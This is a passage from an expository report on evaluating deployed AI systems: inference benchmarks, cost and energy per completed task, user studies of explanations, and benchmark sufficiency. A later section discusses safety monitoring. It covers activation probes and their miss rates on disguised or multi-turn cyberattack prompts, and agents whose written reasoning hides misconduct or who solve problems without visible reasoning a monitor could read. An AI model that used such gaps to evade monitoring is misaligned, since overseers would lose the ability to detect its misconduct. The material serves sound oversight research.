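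The current round, v6.1, came out in September 2026. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a cluster of 512 AMD chips led the DeepSeek-R1 test in both scenarios, while NVIDIA entered its GB300 and GB200 chips in a 288-chip configuration. Because the clusters differed in size, the result doesn't show which chip is faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes a similar problem with the previous round, in which the vendors used different systems, models and scenarios.

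The newer tests resemble agents' work more closely. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (Daws, 2026) describes one that runs agents over several turns on small local devices. A separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, followed in November. NVIDIA (2026) explains that agents carry a growing conversation history from turn to turn, which increases the load on the machines that serve them.

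MLPerf is useful for comparing machines, but the hospital's nurses will send different requests from the ones in MLPerf. The hospital should use the same method with its own questions, keeping their real lengths and arrival times. Random arrivals are a reasonable first guess, but they are realistic only if users act independently, and nurses may all have questions at a change of shift. *InferenceBench* (2026) therefore tests three patterns: all the requests at once, random arrivals and a steady stream.

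The test also has to be long enough to measure the slowest responses. At 60 questions an hour, the hospital would need about 17 hours of peak traffic to see ten questions from the slowest 1%. It can get that much traffic by replaying the busiest hours from several days one after another.

### The cost of an accepted result

Many of a model's attempts fail, and someone has to find out which ones. The *cost per accepted result* is the total spending on attempts and checks divided by the number of results good enough to use.

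Let a be the cost of an attempt, h the cost of checking it and p the probability that it succeeds. Assume that retries are independent and that the check is always right. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − p the process then starts again, so the average number of attempts N satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − p)N

which gives N = 1/p. Each attempt costs a + h, so the cost per accepted result is

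C = (a + h) / p

Suppose model A costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while model B costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time.

| Cost of each check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.83 | $2.22 |
| $2.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $10 | $17.50 | $13.33 |

Model A is much cheaper if checking is free, for example when the team already has automatic tests. If a human check costs $10, model B is cheaper, because A fails more often and its extra failures take up a reviewer's time. The two models cost the same when a check costs $2.50.

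If nobody checks the work, A still costs $0.83 per right answer, but 40% of its answers are wrong, compared with 10% of B's.

A check that misses errors can make a system look cheaper. Suppose the $10 reviewer accepts 20% of wrong answers. A's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 68%, and its apparent cost per accepted result falls from $17.50 to $15.44, but about 12% of the accepted answers are now wrong. For B the figure is about 2%. If m is the share of errors that the check misses and D the damage from each, the cost per correct result is

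C = [a + h + (1 − p)mD] / p

With damage of $100 per missed error, A costs $30.83 and B $15.56, so the missed errors widen B's lead.

The formula can also show when a worse check is the better buy. Suppose an automatic check costs $0.10 and misses 20% of errors. With model B and damage of $100 per missed error, each correct result costs $4.56, far less than the $13.33 with a perfect human check. If each missed error does $1,000 of damage, the automatic check brings the cost to $24.56 and the human is worth paying for. (Missed dangerous interactions still don't belong in such a calculation.)

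Retries may also not be independent. Suppose A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. If the buyer gives up on a task after three failed attempts, A averages three attempts per accepted result instead of 1.67. At $10.50 per attempt, each accepted result costs $31.50, and 40% of the tasks remain unfinished.

Testers should calculate the attempt cost from failures as well as successes. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026), the average failed run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as the average successful one, depending on the task and setup. Failed agents often keep working until they reach a limit.

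### Moving along the curve of cost against success

A model doesn't have a single cost and success rate, because its owner can change both. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) plots cost against success rate for complete agents. Its data come from 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 to run. A system is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other tested system is cheaper and at least as successful. A buyer who cares only about cost and success can usually ignore systems that aren't on it.

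On a HAL test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much to run. Ignoring the cost of checking results, each success cost about 4.5 times as much with GPT-5. These models are now old, but later ones show similar trade-offs.

Retries are one way to move along the curve. With a perfect check, allowing up to k attempts raises the success rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Model A's success rate would rise from 60% to 94% with up to three attempts, at an average cost of $0.78 per task, because most tasks don't need the third. That beats a single attempt with B, which gives 90% for $2. If each attempt needed the $10 human check, however, A would cost $16.38 per task and B $12.

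Raising a model's *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it acts, is only sometimes worth the extra time and money. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. It scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, but medium took about twice as long and cost about twice as much. On the harder OSWorld2, going from low to medium raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort cost 72% more than medium and added only 0.2 points.

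Too little effort can slow an agent down. On OSWorld, the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, while its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort it generated fewer tokens but needed 56 steps instead of 32.5, partly because it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Kapoor and colleagues had found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs, so a buyer can't assume that more effort will improve or worsen results.

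The scaffold also changes the curve. At low effort on OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% in 74 seconds through a direct connection and 75.6% in 145 seconds through OpenAI's Codex scaffold. At medium effort, the direct connection also reached 75.6%, in 119 seconds. In *JIT-Agent* (2026), a scaffold that adapts to each task raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on a search benchmark by 4.7 points over the best fixed scaffold and cut the cost per case from $0.131 to $0.066.

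The cost of checking results helps a buyer choose a point on a curve of score against cost. On OSWorld2, GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 75.0% for $7.39 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 59.9% for $2.91. If we treat these scores as success rates (they include some partial credit), Gemini is cheaper per accepted result when checking each attempt costs less than about $15. Above that, Astra is cheaper.

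Some differences between systems on a curve are noise. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalysed HAL's records and found that 27 of the 35 steps between neighbouring systems on its frontiers were too small to distinguish from chance. On 48 software tasks, the most successful run cost $170.78, and another that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower, a gap of seven tasks. A standard test needs at least six tasks where one system succeeds and the other fails to rule out chance, even if all six favour the same system, and here each system succeeded on some tasks that the other failed.

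This is a reason to test both systems on the buyer's own tasks before paying five times as much, though it doesn't show that the cheaper one is as good. Srinivasan and Menzies also tried a cheaper way to compare many candidates, in which the tester gives each a small budget, drops the worse half and repeats. When they replayed the old results on the software tasks, this method reached their target for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. The target was to choose, 80% of the time, an affordable system that the data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. The calculation assumed that testers knew the cost of each task in advance, which they usually don't.

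### Energy per completed task

Energy matters most for robots and other devices that run on batteries or have trouble staying cool. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), an October survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes energy per completed task as often more informative than a chip's power draw. A fast setup may draw more power but finish sooner, while a slow one may leave a robot using energy to hold its position.

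To measure energy per success, a tester reads the device's power at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results. The tester then divides this total, which should include failed runs, by the number of successes. Li and colleagues did this for agents that build and repair computer models of electrical equipment. The model gpt-oss-120b used the least energy per run, with a median of 8.6 kilojoules, but it succeeded in only 8 of 111 repair runs, so it used 215 kilojoules per success.

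That is still only about a cent's worth of electricity, and Li and colleagues found that labour and waiting time cost more. But the same arithmetic applies to time. On tasks that required building a model from scratch, one agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens and in 32 of 62 with twice that limit. Doubling the limit cut the time per solved task from about 70 hours to 5.2.

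Energy estimates based on rated power or total token count can be far too high. The device could draw up to 140 watts but used only 33 to 38 while generating text, so multiplying its rated power by the running time would overstate the energy about fourfold. An estimate from the total token count would be about 17 times too high, because the server had already processed most of the input on earlier turns and reused the results.

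The *Physical AI* survey recommends recording the device and the numerical precision, and testing over long runs at the intended temperature limit. Each can change the result:

- *Device.* A speedup on one chip may not carry over to another. Settings matter too: in a separate test, Li and colleagues halved their chip's clock speed and cut energy use by 66% with almost no change in running time.
- *Precision.* Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits saves memory, but it speeds up the model only if the chip supports that format. It can also harm delicate movements, such as those just before a gripper touches an object, so testers have to measure success again.
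- *Heat.* Hot chips slow themselves down to avoid damage. In the model of a robot's chip in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026), this makes the 95th-percentile response time about 2.5 times as long. A two-minute test on a cool chip would miss the effect.

Reports should also state which parts of the machine the meter covered. Li and colleagues measured only the graphics processor, so the whole machine used more energy than they reported. Customers of a closed cloud model can't measure its energy use and have to rely on the provider.

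Chip makers often report throughput per watt instead of energy per completed task. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt on agent workloads over NVIDIA's previous generation. A data centre can use that figure to compare machines, but converting it into energy per completed task also requires knowing how much work a task takes and how often the agent succeeds.

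### Figures that others can recompute

Efficiency figures go out of date quickly. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software improvements alone made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times as fast between the April and September rounds of MLPerf. Some of HAL's cost figures for OpenAI's o3 use old prices of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the later prices of $2 and $8, the same runs would cost a fifth as much.

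But a choice of model can remain right after prices change. In the example with a $10 check, B would still be cheaper if both models became free, at $11.11 against $16.67, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. The buyer would need to reconsider only if checking became much cheaper or the success rates changed.

When prices do matter, anyone can update the cost if the tester has recorded the tokens. Providers charge less for input that they have stored in a *cache* and can reuse on later turns. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the cost of a model call as

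C = (I − R − W)p_I + R p_R + W p_W + O p_O

where I is the total input, R the part read from the cache, W the part written to it and O the output, each in tokens. The p terms are the matching prices per token. Suppose an agent uses a million input tokens, 900,000 of them from the cache, and writes 10,000 output tokens. At $2 per million for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $8 for output, the task costs $0.46. Charging all the input at the full price would give $2.08. A similar accounting problem seems to explain why HAL listed one run at $489.29 when the reconstructed cost was $41.76.

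A report that others can update would include:

| What to record | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Date, model version, scaffold, reasoning effort and token limit | Recognise when the system has changed |
| New input, cached input and output tokens for every attempt | Apply new prices |
| Number of attempts and successes on each task | Work out the effect of retries |
| Minutes spent on checking and share of errors missed | Apply local wages and costs of error |
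| Arrival pattern, request lengths and all response times | Apply a different time limit |
| Device, number of chips, precision, temperature and what the power meter covered | Compare energy use fairly |

The tasks have to be representative too. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest software tasks cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty tasks. The medium tasks distinguish best between agents, but a tester who measured only those would have underestimated the cost of the full set by about 20%.

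Response times are harder to update than costs because they depend on a provider's servers and on how many other customers are using them. The hospital can't calculate this month's delays from last spring's figures, so it should replay its recorded busy hours each time it reruns its fixed set of questions, and also if nurses start to complain about the wait.

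## Measuring interpretability in use

The cost of a correct result depends partly on how long someone takes to check each answer and how many errors the check misses. An interpretable system should reduce at least one of these. If the hospital's drug tool quotes the patient's last potassium reading and links to the relevant guideline, a pharmacist may be able to check its advice in one minute instead of ten. A fluent paragraph of reasons may instead make the pharmacist feel better informed but miss more errors.

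It is practical for someone deploying a system to define interpretability by what it lets people do. A user may want to check an answer, an overseer may want to notice when the system has done something wrong, and an engineer may want to find out why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* similarly divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards.

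A feature can help with one of these jobs and not the others. A link to a guideline helps the pharmacist check a dose but doesn't help an engineer find out why the model got the dose wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers can't measure interpretability directly. They can only change something about a system, such as whether users see its inner workings, and measure what people then do.

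In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a system doesn't need explanations if its errors do little harm, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system well enough to trust it. They give the example of software that sorts post by postal code. Explanations matter more when nobody can list all the ways a system might fail.

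### Three ways to test it

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of test:

- *Application-grounded*: real users do the real task. Pharmacists might review drug advice with and without explanations while researchers count the errors they catch.
- *Human-grounded*: people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will answer.
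- *Functionally grounded*: nobody takes part. Researchers score a substitute for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses.

The application-grounded test matches deployment because it keeps the users and their work, which are part of C in the formula B = f(M, S, C). It is also the slowest and most expensive kind of test. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, found that researchers in the field rarely use it.

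Doshi-Velez and Kim see a place for all three, provided that they inform one another. For example, functionally grounded tests work best after experiments with people have shown that the substitute is good. The hospital could use simpler tests to reject poor explanation formats, then have pharmacists try the best two, though such tests can also favour the wrong system.

### Transparent models and missed mistakes

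Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a formula that added or subtracted an amount for each feature of an apartment. In the first experiment, everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see the formula.

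People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so that version was the most interpretable by this human-grounded test. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

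The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see the formula got better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. A hospital can't attach such a note to every unusual patient, because nobody has identified them all in advance. It could ask pharmacists to form their own view before they read the tool's advice, but that would take more time.

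Language models can overload people in a similar way. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites an experiment in which users saw each step of a model's workflow. They became more critical, but they also had more to take in, and the users and the model together performed no better.

### Do a language model's explanations help people catch errors?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI model, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources or both.

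| What came with the answer | People's accuracy when the model was right | People's accuracy when the model was wrong | Confidence when the model was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, people became less accurate and more confident. Sources improved accuracy in both cases, though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

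The best format depends on how often the model is right and how serious its errors are. If these accuracy rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, people would get 62.7% of questions right with the bare answer, 69.2% with sources, 72.1% with an explanation and 74.2% with both. But they would catch more of the model's errors with sources alone. Having both would suit a quiz player, whereas sources alone would probably suit a hospital worried about missing dangerous drug interactions.

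Someone who accepted every answer from that model would score 90%, better than people did with any of the formats. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. Pharmacists should have better instincts about drugs, so the hospital can't use this table to estimate how often they would catch errors.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of the continent's population at more than two-thirds, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. With only three such cases, differences between the questions may account for some of the effect, but software that highlights contradictions would be worth testing.

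Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that most participants couldn't solve. They gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with a model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

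| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers about as often. They were also as accurate overall as people who saw arguments for and against each answer (60.4%). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that a model's reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help them tell the difference.

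The group given arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

The study also shows that asking people whether an explanation helped isn't enough. People rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time, yet the one-sided argument led them to accept the most wrong answers. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, barely better than guessing. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

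*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a small study in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that involved assessing trustworthiness. Explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But average accuracy also rises if an explanation persuades people to follow a model that is usually right. To show whether people are getting better at catching errors, a study has to report results separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong.

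The hospital could run such a test by mixing known errors into copies of real cases, so that no planted error reaches a patient. Half of the pharmacists would see explanations. The hospital would count the wrong answers each group catches, the right answers it rejects and the minutes it spends. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70% would require about 90 wrong answers in each group, and more if each pharmacist reviews many of them.

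Half of the answers in these experiments were wrong. If only 2% of the real tool's answers are wrong, pharmacists may get used to approving everything. But testing at that rate would require each group to review 4,500 answers to see 90 errors. A reasonable compromise is to use many planted errors when comparing explanation formats, then check the better format in a longer session with few errors.

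### Benchmarks don't measure support for checking

Developers' usual benchmarks provide little information about interpretability in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders examine 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, Chatbot Arena and τ-bench, for eight features of interaction with users. One feature was verification support, or help with checking an output. The coders gave a benchmark 2 if it explicitly measured a feature, 1 if it touched on it and 0 if it ignored it. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on verification support.

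Some of those zeros are debatable. One coder initially gave the benchmark HELM a 1. Under the written rules, a benchmark also gets a 1 if it includes explanations without testing whether they help, which could describe two others that rely on written reasoning. But even a benchmark that scores 1 doesn't measure whether people can check the output. Kim and colleagues measured exactly this, so the gap is in standard benchmarks rather than in research as a whole.

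Vishwarupe and colleagues propose adding a rating for verification support to existing benchmarks such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. That would be easy, but the helpfulness ratings in Palod's study suggest that voters might reward persuasive answers. Planting wrong answers and counting how many the voters catch would be a better test.

A buyer can't close the gap just by adding a standard prompt. The scaffold test used a prompt that told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. The prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the maximum score for verification support but didn't improve GPT-4o's score.

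GPT-4o can provide this kind of support. In a sample conversation outside the scored test, it answered the same type of prompt by listing its assumptions about the patient's kidneys and naming a blood test to check its advice. A vendor could show a buyer that conversation in good faith, even though the model rarely did the same in the scored transcripts.

Claude's high score has limits too. Across the four prompts, it offered about as much support on questions that already contained the necessary details (0.75) as on questions that didn't (0.79). Users might start to skip warnings that appear every time. The coders scored only the text, and no users tried to catch errors with it, so the evaluation was closest to a functionally grounded test. The hospital would still need to find out whether its pharmacists catch more mistakes with Claude's version.

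### Probes that read a model's internal activity

People overseeing a large service can't read every conversation, but software can check them all. A *probe*, for example, is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Engineers collect activations for requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then train the probe to tell the two kinds of request apart.

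The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and w is a list of weights learned in training. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. This costs very little, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was distribution shift. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts made up mostly of harmless computer code. Averaging across tokens explains much of this failure, since 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 harmless ones contribute only about 0.01% of the average.

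Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average creates the opposite problem, false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt contains many tokens that might score high. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long requests. For further experiments, the researchers chose a probe that averages the scores over each stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long requests. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

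The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text, missed 14% and 21% respectively. The researchers therefore used the probe's result in clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although these estimates are very uncertain.

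These findings helped Google deploy probes in user-facing Gemini products. The error rates come from tests whose ordinary requests included samples of real traffic, but the researchers constructed the long prompts and many of the attacks, so error rates in live use could differ.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe will raise mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Let π be the share of requests that are true cases, s the share of those that the probe catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

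πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a probe catches 99% of true cases and flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, the results would be:

| True cases | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of requests, as in a balanced test | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| One request in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |

The probe is equally accurate in both rows, but harmless requests are so common in the second that false alarms on 1% of them far outnumber the true cases. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to show that the rate was that low.

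Kramár and colleagues allowed for this when they set the threshold by giving the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, a missed attack would be treated as about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm if one request in 10,000 were an attack.

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. It would be far too high for banning users, but it may be fine for deciding which requests to check again. With 400 questions a day at the hospital, the probe would raise about four false alarms a day, which a pharmacist could review even if a true case appeared only once every 25 days. A service with 10 million requests a day would get about 100,000 false alarms and would need an automatic second check.

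If the second check were as accurate as the probe and its errors were independent of the probe's, about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if both wrongly flagged the same requests. This is a real risk when screening for cyberattacks, because a student's question about a famous break-in can resemble an attacker's. The probe DeepMind chose flagged 6.7% of such harmless security questions, nearly ten times its rate on other short requests.

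### Written reasoning as evidence

A probe's alarm doesn't show what went wrong. The reasoning that many models write before they answer seems to offer an explanation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that this source of evidence may be fragile. How useful the reasoning is depends on who is using it.

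A user can check an answer without knowing how the model reached it. If a tool's reasoning includes a potassium level of 5.4, a pharmacist can look for that figure in the patient's record, even if the model chose its advice in some other way.

An engineer looking for the cause of an error does need the reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that it often doesn't, and that correct answers can follow from faulty reasoning. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so the hospital's engineers may have even less information.

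Engineers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause. Suppose the tool recommends the wrong dose and gives the patient's weight as the reason. If engineers change the weight in a copy of the record and the dose stays the same over several runs, weight probably wasn't the reason. To measure whether the written reasoning helps engineers, the hospital could plant a known fault, such as a missing kidney result, and compare how quickly engineers find it with and without the reasoning.

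An overseer needs to know how often an agent's reasoning reveals misconduct when it occurs. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs and never mentions misconduct in the others. If its reasoning reveals 80% of the bad runs, a run with clean reasoning has about a 0.2% chance of being bad. If it reveals only 20% of them, the chance is about 0.8%, only slightly lower than the 1% chance before the overseer read the reasoning. In either case, a stated plan to break a rule is strong evidence of misconduct.

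In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the institute's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can do so for maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model that doesn't need to write down its steps can do more that a monitor reading its reasoning won't see. Overseers should therefore remeasure, for each new model, the share of misconduct that its reasoning reveals, using test runs in which the agent's actions alone show whether it broke a rule. They should also keep complete records of the agent's actions, because it still has to call a tool to change a prescription, whatever it writes beforehand.

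## When comparing task scores is enough to choose a model

Few organisations have the resources to run load tests, replays and trials with their own staff for every model they might buy. Many instead compare the models' scores on the same isolated tasks and choose the one that scores highest, and this task-level comparison is sometimes enough.

Mansouri and Arai (2026) give an exact condition in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*: a benchmark supports a decision only if the same decision is right for every candidate with the same results. Suppose a hospital is comparing two models that both answer 85% of drug questions correctly, but one of them reveals other patients' details to anyone who asks. The hospital should reject that model and could buy the other, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

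Write E for the evidence about a model and D for the right decision. The condition holds if there is a rule r such that

D = r(E)

for every candidate. The two models have the same E but different values of D, so no such rule exists. Further analysis of the same results can't help, because any average or error bar calculated from E will also be the same for both models. The hospital has to measure something new, such as how often each model reveals patients' details.

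Evidence can also be enough for some decisions but not others. Suppose the hospital has ten candidates and knows only whether each scored above 70%. Four scored below and are too inaccurate to use. Six scored above, but two of them leak patients' details. The hospital can reject the first four using the score alone, but it would need a privacy test to decide on the other six.

### When the score misses the deciding property

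Mansouri and Arai used a simulation to show that confidence in a measured property need not justify confidence in an unmeasured one. They used *conformal prediction*, which puts a range around each prediction so that the range contains the true value a chosen share of the time, here 95%. The ranges contained the true value of the measured property 94.98% of the time. For an unmeasured property that the deployment depended on, they did so only 10.07% of the time.

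The reason is that a prediction of the deployment property Y can be wrong in two ways:

|Y − ŷ| ≤ δ + Rg

Here ŷ is the prediction, δ is the largest error in what the benchmark measures, g is the size of the part of Y that the benchmark can't detect, and R is how far candidates can differ in that part. More tasks and better marking reduce δ but leave Rg unchanged. With no measurement error, the simulated benchmark settled the decision for every candidate when g was 0, for 69.9% when it was 0.5, and for 45.4% when it was 1. The researchers chose these values of g, so neither the 45.4% nor the 10.07% is an estimate for any real benchmark.

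Another analysis used real data from JARVIS, a public collection of materials research. Fifteen models had predicted each material's formation energy, which is related to its stability. The task was to decide whether the material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeded a threshold. Decisions based on the predicted formation energy were wrong 20.3% of the time. A more cautious rule, which was to decide only the clear cases and look up the band gap for the others, cut false decisions to 0.128%.

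That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the cautious rule decided only 2.46% of cases from formation energy and looked up the answer for the rest. About 5% of the decisions based on formation energy were wrong, and they accounted for all the remaining errors.

For every 100 materials, the rule avoided about 20.2 errors and needed 97.5 measurements, so measuring is worthwhile if a measurement costs less than 20.7% as much as an error. In Tox21, a set of toxicity tests on chemicals, the simple rule was wrong only 1.19% of the time, so a measurement would have to cost less than 1.18% as much as an error.

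The Tox21 data also show that the exact condition is too strict for most purposes. Mansouri and Arai count 97.9% of the data as ambiguous, although the simple rule was nearly always right. A group of 200 chemicals with one exception is ambiguous by their definition, but someone who predicted the majority result for the whole group would be wrong only once.

The condition applies to language models, because the proof doesn't depend on what the candidates are, but the error rates probably don't carry over. The study included no language models, and the closest experiment was a small comparison of eight classifiers of handwritten digits. Formation energy is also a very poor guide to band gap. The best rule based on it made 89% as many errors as always giving the most common answer, whereas a language model's score on medical questions presumably predicts its usefulness to a hospital better than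 that. A buyer also has only a handful of models to compare, rather than thousands of materials, so it can't group candidates with identical evidence and count the exceptions, and it needs to know how likely the higher scorer is to be better.

### How large a lead is large enough

Suppose a model's value in deployment, measured in percentage points of success, equals its task score plus an error. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and one model's error is independent of another's. If model A leads model B by d points, the difference in their value is

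V_A − V_B = d + e_A − e_B

This is normally distributed with mean d and variance s² + s² = 2s². The probability that A is truly better is therefore

P = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Lead | A is better if s = 5 | A is better if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 61% | 56% |
| 5 points | 76% | 64% |
| 10 points | 92% | 76% |
| 15 points | 98% | 86% |

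A buyer can estimate s from models it has already used. If four earlier models did 4, 12, 6 and 14 points worse in deployment than on the test, the estimate of s is the standard deviation of those drops, about 4.8 points. The average drop of 9 points doesn't matter, because it would affect both candidates equally. An estimate from four models is rough, but it is better than assuming that s is zero, as a buyer does by simply choosing the top scorer.

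The rule's assumptions often fail, and some failures make a lead more reliable. For example, two versions of the same model probably have similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 2s² to s². With a 5-point lead and s = 5, the probability that the leading model is better is then 84% instead of 76%.

A lead is less reliable if s covers only the gap between test and deployment, because the buyer then has to add the noise in the test. A success rate of 80% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points, which raises s from 5 to 6.4 and lowers the probability for a 5-point lead to 71%. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) repeats the advice that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing 80% from 81% takes about 25,000 tasks per model if the models get different tasks.

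The errors may also not average out to zero. If leaked answers inflated A's score by 10 points, its 5-point lead should be a 5-point deficit, and A has only a 24% chance of being the better model.

The top scorer is still the best single guess when there are many candidates, but it is less likely to be the best model. If nine models each score 5 points below A, A has a 76% chance of being better than any particular one but only about a 34% chance of being better than all nine.

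Assuming that errors are normally distributed is most dangerous where safety is concerned, because it means assuming that very large errors almost never happen. Suppose each model has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that the test can't detect and that makes the model unusable. No matter how far A's score is above B's, A will be the wrong choice nearly 5% of the time, when it has the flaw and B doesn't.

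### How well rankings of image classifiers carried over

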